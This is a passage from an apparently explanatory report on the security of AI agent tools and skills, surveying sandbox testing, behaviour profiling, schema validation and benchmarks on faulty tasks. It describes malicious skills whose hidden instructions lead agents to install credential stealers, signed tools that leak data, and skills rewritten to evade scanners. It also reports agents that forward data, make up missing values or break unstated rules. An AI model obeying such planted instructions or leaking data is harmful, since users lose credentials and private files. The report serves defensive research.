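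Something similar happened in May 2026 with Nx Console, an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, reports that a malicious build was available for about 18 minutes under a verified-publisher badge. GitHub's security chief identified the build as the starting point of an intrusion in which attackers copied about 3,800 of the company's internal repositories. Like a signature, a badge identifies the publisher but does not show what a particular release does.

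Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, tested signatures. They wrote and properly signed MCP tools that did their advertised jobs but also contained hidden code for leaking data. Every release passed the signature check. The team then ran 51 attack cases three times each, with marked secrets among the user's files, and counted a disclosure when a secret reached a destination that was not allowed to have it.

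In one group of attacks, the tool passed on files that it had permission to read but did not need. Even with a valid signature and a pinned key, 9 of 15 runs in this group disclosed data, as did 114 of 153 runs across all the attacks. In six of the 114, the agent forwarded the data, not the tool. These figures show that hidden code can run unhindered in a tool with a valid signature, but they do not measure how common such tools are, because the team wrote the attacks.

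Labelling tool outputs by confidentiality and restricting which files and internet hosts a tool could reach worked better, reducing the total to 51. Many of the remaining attacks hid the data in requests to a permitted host. The team's own method runs each call in temporary copies of the tool and gives each copy only the data that its destination may see. No run disclosed data under this method.

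### Skills that turned malicious after six days

In August 2026, Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* described two families of skills that imitated skills from the popular AI tools Paperclip and Browser Use. The Paperclip family shows why the date of a scan matters. An account copied the whole Paperclip project on July 2, and the copied skills appeared on Skills.sh on July 5, still identical to the genuine ones. On July 11, the account added setup instructions that led agents to download and run a program for stealing passwords and access keys. The skills were on Skills.sh's trending list the same day.

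By August 2, Skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the family. Nobody knows how many people installed the skills, since the figure adds up installs of every skill in the family, counts repeat installs by the same user, and includes installs from before July 11. GitHub and Vercel, which runs Skills.sh, removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report, though copies may remain elsewhere.

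The same account also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python code. Security researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the altered skills stayed up for about three weeks.

The main file of each skill described ordinary tasks. The harmful instructions were in a second document, which the agent opened only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. A hash of the main file alone could miss the change, so a pin has to cover the whole folder. Pinning the whole folder would still have helped only people who installed a skill in the first six days and later updated it, because anyone who installed one after July 11 would have pinned the malicious version.

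Zenity (2026) also said it had found dozens of malicious skills in public registries, including one that had over 250,000 installs and went undetected for several months. The company sells security products for agents (The Next Web, *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*), so it has an interest in the problem looking large. Still, the dated record of changes to the Paperclip copies is detailed, and both platforms acted on it.

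### Changes that a local hash cannot detect

A hash can reveal changes only in the text or files it was computed from. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports a June 2026 demonstration by the security firm AIR, which got a skill past several scanners and later changed the web page that the skill's instructions linked to. The skill's own files stayed the same, so their hash would not have changed.

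Material that a skill links to can also become harmful without the skill's author intending it. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, describes web addresses that developers had used as placeholders, some of which now redirect visitors to scams.

A client also cannot inspect the code on a remote server. The server's operator can rewrite a tool's code without changing its definition, and a client that pins the definition will not detect the change. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 published servers eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses although their recorded versions had not changed. Three were weather tools with legitimate updates, and one was a tool for recommending Amazon documentation. The other three changed their error messages after a reinstall,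 because they accepted a range of versions of a library they depended on. The team found no evidence of malice in any of the seven.

ProbeID is a method for detecting such changes. At approval, it records the tool's responses to as many as 512 harmless requests. Later it repeats a random selection of them and compares the answers, ignoring details such as timestamps. If an altered tool answers differently on a fraction *φ* of inputs, the chance that *m* random requests include at least one of those inputs is

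1 − (1 − *φ*)^*m*

If a tool's behavior has changed on 5% of inputs, testing it on 8 randomly selected requests has about a 34% chance of detecting the change, and testing it on 64 has about a 96% chance. The selection has to stay secret, because an attacker who knew which requests would be tested could make the tool answer only those correctly.

Chen and colleagues also tried the method in a working agent, on 16 tasks that used servers with deliberately altered tools. With the check, the number of tasks in which the agent received wrong values fell from 15 to 9. The remaining errors came from two tools whose recorded requests never triggered the altered behaviour, so repeating more of those requests would not have helped. The agent scored 100% for task success with and without the check, so the wrong values did not show up in that score.

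## Testing what a tool does before it is admitted

A reviewer can find out what a tool does by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to real data, and recording its actions in a behaviour profile. Scanning the tool's text and pinning its definition don't show what it does when it runs. Security researchers tested other kinds of software this way long before agents. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Hulk ran 48,332 browser extensions in 2014 and that SkillExplorer ran 30,801 voice-assistant skills in 2020.

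### Building a behaviour profile

Take the weather tool that also copies a file of passwords. A reviewer could profile it in five steps:

1. Record the tool's purpose. It reports the weather for a place, so it has to contact a weather service but has no reason to read personal files.
2. Set up an isolated environment with harmless substitutes, such as a fake password file, fake access keys and an imitation weather service.
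3. Call the tool with an ordinary argument, "York", and log the files it opens, the processes it starts and the addresses it contacts.
4. Compare the log with the purpose. Reporting the weather does not require reading the password file.
5. Compare the log with known adversarial behaviour. Reading credentials and then sending data to an outside address is a familiar pattern of theft.

The first step is hard because authors rarely give a usable account of what their tools need. The skill format lets an author list tools that the agent may use without asking the user. Pandey and colleagues examined 6,061 skills with readable headers and found such a list in only 13%. Of those lists, 59% left out something that the skill's files could do. Testing systems therefore usually infer a tool's purpose from its description, which an attacker may have written.

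### ToolGuardian's evidence and rules

Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, present a system that collects four kinds of evidence about a tool:

- **Descriptions**, including the documentation and package details, show what the tool is supposed to do. ToolGuardian treats them as unproven claims.
- **System calls** are a running program's requests to the operating system. They reveal file access, new processes and network connections, but not whether a connection carries a weather request or stolen data.
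- **Mock execution** means running the tool with realistic inputs and imitation services. It shows which data the tool read and what it sent, but only for the code that those inputs reached.
- **Source analysis** covers code that did not run during the test. It can also flag code that would never run, and it is impossible without the source.

ToolGuardian turns this evidence into short facts, for example that a tool has network access or that it used the network without declaring it. It then applies rules written in answer set programming, a logic language in which a solver works out what follows from a set of facts. The paper illustrates the language with this rule:

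```
deny(Tool) :-
  capability(Tool, shell_exec),
  network_access(Tool).
```

Under one rule, ToolGuardian rejects any tool that can both run shell commands and use the network. It can also admit a tool outright, with a warning or with restrictions. The same facts always produce the same decision, and a reviewer can see which rule produced it.

Ravindran and Deochake tested the system on eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants of real open-source tools. The variants kept the original descriptions. The team added the kinds of evidence one at a time:

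| Evidence used | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Harmless tools rejected (of 8) | Deny-class F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 5 | 5 | 0.56 | 50% |
| Plus system calls | 5 | 0 | 0.77 | 81% |
| Plus mock execution | 6 | 0 | 0.86 | 88% |
| Plus source analysis | 7 | 2 | 0.82 | 81% |

Deny-class F1 is the F1 score for rejecting malicious tools. With descriptions alone, the rules rejected as many harmless tools as malicious ones, which is unsurprising when the malicious tools have harmless tools' descriptions. When the rules also used evidence from running the tools, they rejected no harmless ones. Source analysis exposed one more malicious tool but also led the rules to reject two harmless ones, including a terminal controller whose code can run programs and capture the screen.

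The 88% accuracy figure overstates how well ToolGuardian would serve a user. With mock execution, ToolGuardian restricted all eight harmless tools, including a weather tool, and the figure counts all eight as correctly admitted. It also placed a restriction or a warning on the two malicious tools it did not reject.

Ravindran and Deochake also gave the same facts to a hand-written risk score and to a language model. At the mock-execution level, both matched the logic rules' F1 of 0.86, so the evidence seems to have mattered more than the decision method.

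Sixteen tools are far too few to estimate error rates. Catching six of eight malicious tools is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 97%, and rejecting none of eight harmless tools is compatible with a false-rejection rate as high as 37% (exact 95% confidence intervals). These ranges assume that the tools are a random sample, but three of the eight malicious ones are variants of the same GitHub client. The test does show that running a tool can expose differences that its description conceals.

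### Running MCP servers in a sandbox

Testing a server by running it also avoids the need for a parser for its programming language. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) compares static and dynamic analysis in a toolkit called mcp-sec-audit. The static part searches Python code and tool definitions for risky patterns. The dynamic part starts the server in a container, sends hostile test inputs to its tools, and records system calls, file activity and network connections with eBPF, a monitoring feature of the Linux kernel.

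The team ran static and dynamic analysis on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Dynamic analysis flagged all nine. Static analysis flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, because the static analyser does not support JavaScript. This result is therefore not evidence that static analysis works badly on JavaScript code.

The perfect dynamic score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the test included no harmless servers. A system that flagged everything would have scored just as well. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws ranged from prompt injection to outdated packages. The scores probably reflected something those servers had in common, such as the way they start, rather than their individual flaws.

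*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower test that gives more specific evidence. The system puts unique marker values into files, environment variables and tool arguments, then searches the tool's output for them. If a marker from a private file appears in the output, the tool has passed private data to the model. On 30 programs with known behaviour, the system raised 16 correct alarms and no false ones, and missed two cases (precision 1.0, recall 0.889).

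Real servers were much harder to test. Of 100 popular MCP repositories, the team could run only 35. Most of the others failed to build, start or complete the opening exchange of messages. The team then got 33 of the 35 running again and made further calls to them, avoiding tools that looked destructive. It found markers in the output of 12, but a marker alone does not confirm a vulnerability. One server had revealed an environment variable, which could be serious, while another had only repeated an invalid name in an error message.

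Comparing declared and observed network use on the same 33 servers gave mixed results:

| | Network activity observed | None observed |
|---|---|---|
| Tools declare network-related abilities | 5 | 14 |
| Tools declare none | 4 | 10 |

A reviewer would want to examine the four servers in the lower left. Tan and colleagues suggest that the servers' descriptions may be incomplete, or that the program that classified the descriptions made mistakes. The 14 servers in the upper right may simply have needed an account or an argument that the test did not supply.

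*My Credentials, Please* (2026) describes a similar system for testing file access. It infers which files each MCP tool should be able to read, then replays malicious calls and a harmless one against fake credentials to see whether the tool stays within those limits.

### Why an ordinary run reveals little

A skill may have many functions, and one session usually uses only a few. Pandey and colleagues ran nearly all of 6,309 skills from two marketplaces in a sandbox, mostly once each. Half of the skills contained evidence that they could run shell commands, but the team observed only about one in twelve of all the skills running them.

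The team also compared which skills each method flagged as threats. Reading the files flagged 292 skills that the sandbox stage did not, the sandbox stage flagged 33 that reading did not, and only 11 were flagged by both. It is hard to know which flags were right, because a language model made the judgements at each stage and two of the three kinds of threat that the sandbox stage reported were already known to cause false alarms. Metano Labs, where three of the paper's five authors work, built the scanner, and nobody outside has evaluated it.

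### Probes aimed at a suspected behaviour

*Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) tries to improve on ordinary runs by designing the test around the skill. A language model first reads the skill and lists the sensitive things it might touch, such as files, the agent's memory or a web service. The model then writes tasks that would lead the skill to use them and prepares the environment those tasks need. For a file organiser suspected of sending some files elsewhere, the system would put a fake credentials file in the folder and ask the agent to organise the folder. If the skill needs an app that the sandbox lacks, such as Gmail, the system supplies a fake version that records how the skill tries to use it. If a run fails before reaching the suspected behaviour, another model tries to repair the setup and run the test again.

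A language model then reads the trace and gives one of four verdicts: the agent completed the task harmlessly, it carried out a harmful action, it recognised and refused a harmful action, or the evidence is inconclusive. A refusal still counts against the skill because another agent might comply.

Lan and Xiao tested their system on 50 malicious and 50 harmless skills for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. It caught 44 malicious skills and wrongly flagged four harmless ones, for an accuracy of 90%. The most accurate static scanner caught 35 and wrongly flagged six. A version of that scanner with a language model caught 49 but wrongly flagged 45 of the 50 harmless skills.

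In another test, an automated attacker repeatedly rewrote 20 malicious skills. Two static scanners caught all 20 originals, but one caught none after the first round and the other caught none after the second. Runtime Skill Audit still caught 19 or 20 in every round. The test shows that the static scanners were fragile, but it is weaker evidence that Runtime Skill Audit can withstand a determined attacker, because in each round the attacker kept the versions that best avoided the static scanners and never tried to avoid the runtime test.

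### SkillSentry's two questions

An agent may read files or run commands whether or not a particular skill is installed. Pandey and colleagues ran a smaller group of skills alongside control runs. Every control run included shell commands and reads of environment variables, so seeing them with a skill installed was no evidence about the skill.

*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around two questions. The first is whether an effect disappears when the skill is disabled, which would show that the skill caused it. The second is whether the advertised task needs that effect, in which case it may be legitimate.

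SkillSentry first writes a "capability contract", a list of the resources and operations that the advertised task requires. It then searches the skill's files for anything that might exceed the contract and designs a test for each suspicion. Every test has two environments. One contains only what the task needs, and the other adds a decoy that could trigger the suspected behaviour, such as a fake credential. The agent performs the same task four times, with and without the skill in each environment.

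One skill in the test was described as having a cleanup script that would delete temporary files only after the user confirmed. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and ran the task without confirming, once with the skill enabled and once with it disabled. The files were deleted only when the skill was enabled. Another skill was described as sending text to an online service and returning emotion scores. SkillSentry accepted the request to that service as part of the task, but the skill also read local files and credentials and ran two shell commands. None of these extra actions happened when the task ran without the skill.

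SkillSentry reports a violation only if an effect occurred, not if an action was merely attempted. The skill's files must also explain the effect, and the effect must fall outside the contract.

Li and colleagues compared it with seven scanner configurations on three collections of skills. HarmfulSkillBench contains only harmful skills, so it has no false-positive rate. (MalSkillBench is not the same collection as MaliciousSkillBench.)

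| Detector | HarmfulSkillBench recall | SkillTrustBench recall | SkillTrustBench false-positive rate | MalSkillBench recall | MalSkillBench false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector, static | 6.0% | 82.1% | 28.4% | 47.2% | 20.7% |
| SkillSpector, language model on | 10.0% | 91.2% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 20.9% |
| Cisco, default | 2.5% | 79.1% | 30.5% | 44.7% | 13.1% |
| Cisco, with data-flow analysis | 5.0% | 81.2% | 37.1% | 51.8% | 18.2% |
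| Cisco, language model on | 5.0% | 97.0% | 53.7% | 96.2% | 38.8% |
| Skill Vetter, run by Hermes | 86.5% | 97.0% | 42.9% | 97.6% | 9.2% |
| Skill Vetter, run by OpenClaw | 89.0% | 97.5% | 49.5% | 98.7% | 3.9% |
| SkillSentry | 99.5% | 96.1% | 4.2% | 94.7% | 2.3% |

Skill Vetter is a set of instructions for an agent to review a whole skill package. On MalSkillBench, it caught more malicious skills than SkillSentry with only slightly more false alarms. SkillSentry's advantage is much clearer on SkillTrustBench, where every other detector flagged at least 28% of the harmless skills. The static version of SkillSpector caught 82% of the malicious skills on SkillTrustBench, but none on MaliciousSkillBench, where it received only the instruction text.

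Both questions help to prevent false alarms. SkillSentry's average false-positive rate on the two mixed collections was 3.2%, and it rose to 10% when the team removed either the comparison with the skill disabled or the review of whether the task needed the effect. Reading the files first was even more important, because ordinary tasks rarely triggered the hidden behaviour. When the team ran skills without using their source to plan the tests, recall fell to between 2% and 8%.

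Li and colleagues also tested skills that attackers had rewritten using four published methods. SkillSentry caught at least 98% of the rewritten skills for three of the methods and 76% for the fourth. Skill Vetter, which had performed strongly on the original collections, caught at most 22% for any method. SkillSentry raised more false alarms in these tests, up to 18% in one of the four.

### Combining files, sandbox evidence and judgement

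In a hybrid study, *The Devil Wears Markdown* (November 2026), Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues measured what sandbox evidence adds when the same language model makes the final decision. They collected 400 malicious and 300 harmless skills, used 560 to develop their system, and held out the other 140, of which 80 were malicious, for the final test.

The system first checks the files against 58,674 pattern rules. Next, Claude Opus 4.8 tries out the skill in a sandbox for up to 300 seconds while the system records system calls, network traffic and file changes. The agent is instructed to skip anything dangerous and record what it skipped and why. Finally, a group of language models assesses all the evidence and gives a verdict that cites the relevant files or logs.

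A fixed formula summarises the sandbox evidence for the final stage. Each suspicious pattern starts with 40, 70 or 100 points, depending on its severity. The system then adjusts the score for the quality of the evidence. For example, it multiplies by 0.70 if a harmful instruction appears in the skill's files but the agent did not carry it out, and by 0.85 if the agent blocked a clearly dangerous one. If *e*ₖ is the highest adjusted score, the total is

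*S* = min(100, *e*ₖ + 0.1 × (sum of the other scores) + *B*)

where *B* is a bonus of up to 15 points for independent evidence. Suppose the agent blocked a severe instruction (100 × 0.85 = 85) and the files contain another of medium severity that it did not carry out (70 × 0.70 = 49). The total is 85 + 4.9 = 89.9 before any bonus. The small weight on the other scores keeps many weak signs from adding up to a strong one. The team chose these weights by judgement and did not test how much the results depend on them.

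The first four rows below show the results when the final stage received different evidence. The other rows show the results of existing scanners on the same 140 skills.

| Detector | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | False alarms (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Skill's contents only | 54 | 21 |
| Contents and pattern matches | 28 | 3 |
| Contents and sandbox evidence | 63 | 5 |
| Contents, pattern matches and sandbox evidence | 68 | 5 |
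| Cisco's skill scanner | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco's skill scanner with language model | 68 | 40 |
| YARA rules | 73 | 49 |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 17 |

Sandbox evidence made the largest difference, raising F1 from 0.70 to 0.85. Pattern matches alone made the final stage flag so few skills that it missed most of the malicious ones. But adding pattern matches to the sandbox evidence caught five more malicious skills without any new false alarms, raising F1 to 0.89.

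Some of the improvement may have come from Claude reading the skill rather than running it. Claude read the instructions and explained which commands it had refused, and the sandbox evidence included those notes. The final stage used different models, the largest of them Qwen3.5 122B, so adding sandbox evidence also added another model's opinion. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of that opinion from the effect of running the skill.

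The comparison with Cisco's scanner is also uneven. The full system and Cisco's scanner with its language model each caught 68 malicious skills, and the full system raised five false alarms, compared with 40 for Cisco's. But Cisco's scanner used a model with only 8 billion parameters, and Truong-Le and colleagues caution that the difference can't be credited to their system's design alone.

One of the five false alarms was a research tool whose instructions included the vendor's normal installation command and whose code used an access key to log in to a service. Its sandbox score was 27.5, below the threshold of 35, and the report described the installation command as harmless. Despite the additional evidence, the models in the final stage misread this ordinary behaviour as malicious and gave the tool a score of 92.

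### Untriggered behaviour, imperfect environments and cost

A skill can pass every test if none of them triggers its harmful behaviour. The trigger might be a particular input, a real account, an outside service or a delay longer than the test. Pandey and colleagues found a family of skills with a setup script that changes the agent's configuration. None of the skills' files mention the script, so the agent in the sandbox never ran it.

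Some systems therefore have a separate result for an incomplete test. SkillSentry returns "unresolved" when it cannot reach the behaviour being tested. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) similarly counts a validation run as inconclusive if the agent refuses, time runs out or the suspicious code never runs. A run can clear a suspicion only if it demonstrably reached the suspected operation and the monitoring worked.

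Imitation services and fake files also limit what a test can show, because a skill may behave differently with a real account or a long history of use. When safety restrictions led the agent in the study by Truong-Le and colleagues to skip a dangerous command, the test showed that the skill called for the command but not what would have happened if it had run. The team ran each skill once, so it doesn't know how much the results would vary between runs. It also didn't test the system against attackers who knew how it worked.

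These tests also take much longer than scanning and use far more tokens. On a sample of 200 skills, SkillSentry took an average of 119 seconds and used about 188,000 input tokens per skill. The static scanners took two to eight seconds and used no tokens, while the scanners that relied on a language model took 19 to 51 seconds and used at most 16,000 input tokens. Li and colleagues recommend SkillSentry for high-stakes reviews where accuracy matters more than speed.

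Scanning skills first can reduce the time needed for testing. Pandey and colleagues describe an earlier study by Liu and colleagues that collected 98,380 skills, used static analysis to select 4,287 suspicious ones, and ran only those in a sandbox, confirming 157 as malicious. At SkillSentry's speed, testing the whole collection one skill at a time would take about 135 days, compared with about six days for the selected skills. However, a harmful skill that the scanner misses never reaches the sandbox.

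## Rejecting malformed tasks and malformed calls

A sound tool can still do harm if the request or the call is malformed. Researchers differ on what counts as a malformed task. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) groups missing, ambiguous and contradictory information as "blockers". *System 1 agents* (2026) separates requests that leave out a mandatory argument from requests that no available tool can carry out. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) also includes tasks that are clear and possible but need the user's approval before the agent goes ahead.

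Three faults need different checks. The first is a request that the agent can't carry out as stated. For example, a user asks to move "my meeting with Priya" but has two meetings with her, or the agent has no tool for moving meetings. The second is a call that breaks the tool's schema, and the third is a call that fits the schema but has wrong values.

### Checking a call against its schema

MCP tools describe their inputs in JSON Schema, a standard notation for stating which fields a piece of data may contain and which values they may take. Suppose a user asks an agent to put a 30-minute meeting with Priya in the work calendar for 9 am on 12 March. The calendar tool, `create_event`, has this input schema:

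```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "title": { "type": "string" },
    "date": { "type": "string", "format": "date" },
    "start_time": { "type": "string" },
    "duration_minutes": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 5 },
    "calendar": { "enum": ["work", "personal"] }
  },
  "required": ["title", "date", "start_time"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The model writes this call:

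```json
{
  "name": "create_event",
  "arguments": {
    "title": "Meeting with Priya",
    "start_time": 9,
    "duration": 30,
    "calendar": "office"
  }
}
```

A validator goes through the call in order:

1. **Does the tool exist?** Yes. A call to `make_event` would fail here.
2. **Are all the required arguments present?** No, the date is missing.
3. **Are there any unknown arguments?** Yes. The schema has `duration_minutes` but not `duration`.
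4. **Are the types right?** No. The start time should be text, and the model wrote a number.
5. **Are the values allowed?** No. The calendar must be "work" or "personal".

JSON Schema accepts unknown arguments by default, so the third check works only if the tool's author forbids them, as the last line of this schema does. Without that line, a server might ignore `duration` and create a meeting of some default length. The validator runs all of these checks without a language model, and they also work on a finished trace.

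A tool that rejects a malformed call is working correctly. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), which gives rules for finding faults in tests of agents, counts invalid or unknown arguments, wrong types, missing fields and excessive length as misuse by the agent, not failures of the tool.

Models make many more of these errors when they can't see the schema. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) prompted agents with each tool's name and description but not its parameters. One typical mistake was writing `duration` instead of `duration_minutes`. Showing GPT-4o-mini the schemas raised its accuracy from 28.2% to 54.5%.

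Now suppose the model corrects its call:

```json
{
  "name": "create_event",
  "arguments": {
    "title": "Meeting with Priya",
    "date": "2027-12-03",
    "start_time": "09:00",
    "duration_minutes": 30,
    "calendar": "work"
  }
}
```

This call passes all five checks, but the model has swapped the day and the month, so the meeting is entered in the calendar for 3 December. No check against the schema could catch this mistake.

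### Checking whether the values make sense

SPARC compares a call with the conversation just before the call runs, which gives it a chance to catch an error like the swapped date. It belongs to the Agent Lifecycle Toolkit, an open-source collection of ten components from IBM Research that developers can add to an existing agent. Wright, Tsay and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)*, describe three kinds of check:

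- The **syntactic** check uses fixed rules, much like the five steps above.
- For the **semantic** check, one or more language models judge whether the agent chose a suitable tool, whether each value has a basis in the conversation, whether the model invented anything, and whether some earlier step is still missing. A judge that reads "12 March" in the request and "2027-12-03" in the call has what it needs to notice the error.
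- The **transformation** check looks for mismatched units and formats, such as dates and currencies, and converts them to what the tool expects.

Wright and colleagues tested SPARC on the airline tasks of τ-bench, in which an agent handles customers' bookings. With GPT-4o, the share of tasks solved in a single attempt rose from 0.470 to 0.485, and the share solved in all four attempts rose from 0.260 to 0.300. The airline set has only 50 tasks, so the larger gain amounts to two tasks. The scores are for whole tasks, so they don't show how many wrong calls SPARC caught or how many good ones it rejected.

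Gecko, a simulator in which an agent can rehearse its calls before making them, has a similar checker, which also makes errors. Fixed rules check the call against the schema, and then a helper model checks the values. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a share-price tool whose description asks for a ticker symbol. "Apple Inc." passes the schema check because it is valid text, but the tool needs "AAPL".

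The team tried three helper models on single calls from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calling:

| Helper model | Correct arguments accepted | Schema errors found | Semantic errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 63% |

The helper raised no false alarms but missed about a third of the semantic errors. Both results fit its instruction to accept a value whenever it is uncertain. Its instructions also focus on whether a value suits the tool's description and falls in a sensible range. That check is well suited to a ticker symbol, but the swapped date is harder to catch because 3 December is a sensible date for a meeting.

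### What happens when a wrong value gets through

Gurram measured how much damage one such value does, using simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Except for the calendar, which several sessions shared, the tools always returned the same result for the same arguments, so Gurram could work out what the right answer should have been.

Each model did each task twice, once normally and once with an altered tool call. In the altered run, the test program intercepted the model's first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong value that still fitted the schema. For example, it might change London to Manchester, substitute another patient's number or move a date by 180 days. The agent then received the result of the altered call and could call the tool again if it noticed that something was wrong.

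An automatic scorer checked which tools ran, with which arguments, what they changed, and whether the correct data supported the values in the agent's answer. The results for seven models were:

| Pairs of runs | Errors in normal runs | Errors in altered runs | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,085 | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 points (18.4 to 25.5) |
| The 376 in which the altered run's calls ran cleanly | 26.3% | 71.0% | +44.7 points (38.4 to 51.0) |

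The first figure understates the effect of a wrong value that reaches a tool. In 351 of the pairs, the agent ran no tool in either run, so there was nothing to corrupt and the scorer counted both runs as wrong. The second figure excludes those pairs by including only altered runs in which at least one call executed and none failed validation. It is weaker evidence of cause and effect, because the selection depends on what happened after the alteration.

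Agents often failed to recover. Of the 516 tasks that they got right in the normal run, they got 286 wrong in the altered one. In 157 of those 286, the agent never repeated the call with the right value. The scorer counts that as an error by definition, but in 135 of the 157 the answer also contained values that the correct data didn't support. In another 39 of the 286, the agent refused to answer, which is a much less harmful failure.

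Counting errors during a session didn't help either. A monitor set to stop an agent at its second tool or validation error stopped the agent in 3.2% of runs with altered calls and 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without them.

The experiment shows what happens after a wrong value gets through, but it doesn't measure how often models write one. The models tested are also old, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini-2.0-Flash, and the prompt that hid the schemas made all of them look worse. A current agent might notice more often that it had received Manchester's weather, though the schema still wouldn't help it.

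### Do agents notice missing information and missing tools?

When a request is faulty, the best response is often not to make the call. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this with 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task is complete and the other differs in a single detail, such as a missing argument or tool, that gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask a question. The pairing matters because an agent that always refused would do perfectly on half of the tasks but fail every pair.

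Across 17 models, agents handled 80.6% of the complete tasks correctly and 59.1% of the faulty ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Missing tools were easier to notice than missing arguments. On average, the models handled both tasks correctly in 67% of the pairs with a missing tool and about 51% of those with a missing argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 96.7% and 69.4%, respectively.

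Models have more trouble with missing tools in other tests. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) started with tasks that three strong models could all solve, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. This produced 1,036 impossible tasks, and people who checked a sample agreed that at least 94% were impossible. Each model was told to judge whether the task was feasible before starting and to reply "STOP" if it was not. GPT-5.5 still wrongly continued in 23.5% of cases and Qwen3.5-9B in 73.9%. Dividing the work between a planning model and an executing model reduced the average rate of wrongly continuing from 54.6% to 17.5%. These rates cover only impossible tasks, so they don't measure whether models also stop on feasible ones.

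Results also differ on whether models handle contradictions better than missing information. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) reports that models notice an explicit conflict between constraints far more readily than missing information. In the pairs that Liu and colleagues built, conflicting constraints were harder than missing arguments, and models got both halves right only 33% of the time. The difference may come from how openly the requests state the conflict.

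Agents seldom ask questions, even when a question is what the task needs. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, took 48 tasks and removed or blurred the goal, the context or the rules about what the agent may do. They ran five models in each of four harnesses, the programs that manage the model's loop and its tools. In three of the harnesses, agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of the incomplete tasks, and in the fourth, NullClaw, they asked in 26.6%. The choice of harness made more difference to this rate than the choice of model. The next table gives the results with the information complete and with each part missing:

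| Missing from the task | Task completed | Rules kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Completion rates are low partly because agents that rightly stopped to ask got no reply and couldn't finish. The last row is more worrying for anyone who judges agents by whether they finish the job. Agents that weren't told the rules completed as many tasks as before, but they broke a rule in every task they completed. This is a harsh test, but the agents could have asked what was allowed and rarely did.

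Chen and colleagues tested agents on 516 tasks in simulated versions of everyday apps such as Amazon and Spotify, with a simulated user who could answer questions. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, solved 48.6% of the tasks. On the tasks they failed, agents had asked only 37% to 40% of the necessary questions. When the team gave GPT-5.5 all the answers in advance, its success rate rose from 41.8% to 78.1%, so much of the difficulty lay in finding out what the user wanted. Some agents never noticed that information was missing, while others noticed but made up a value.

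Newer models do better, but not uniformly. In *NFTBench* (2026), a test of agents that handle tradable digital tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 11 of the 13 tasks that call for clarification and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash on six, although both solved 194 of the 213 tasks in the full test. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of the tasks that involved finding information. Of the 609 questions from all models, 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already stated.

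The number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of its judgement. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* uses an F1 score that combines the share of an agent's questions that are relevant with the share of the blockers that it asks about. An agent can't score well by asking about everything or by guessing without asking.

### What follows a rejection

After rejecting a call, a checker usually sends the model an error message and lets it try again. Gecko's message includes the faulty argument and the reason it is faulty, but not the correct value. SPARC returns the type of problem, the evidence for it and a suggested correction.

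A retry often works when the model already has the information it needs. Zhang and colleagues let GPT-4o rehearse simple tasks in Gecko with up to three retries, and accuracy rose from 92.25% to 96.50%, with most of the gain coming from the first retry. The average time per task rose from 7.5 to 18.1 seconds, and the average cost from about 1.0 to 2.6 cents. The argument checker accounts for only part of the gain, because Gecko also judges whether the whole plan would achieve the user's goal. On a set of longer tasks, removing the argument checker lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.5%, while removing the plan check lowered it to 61.5%.

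Retrying can make matters worse if the user never supplied the required information. If a call is rejected because a date is missing, the model may make one up. Any date in the right format will pass the schema check, so the check will no longer catch the error.

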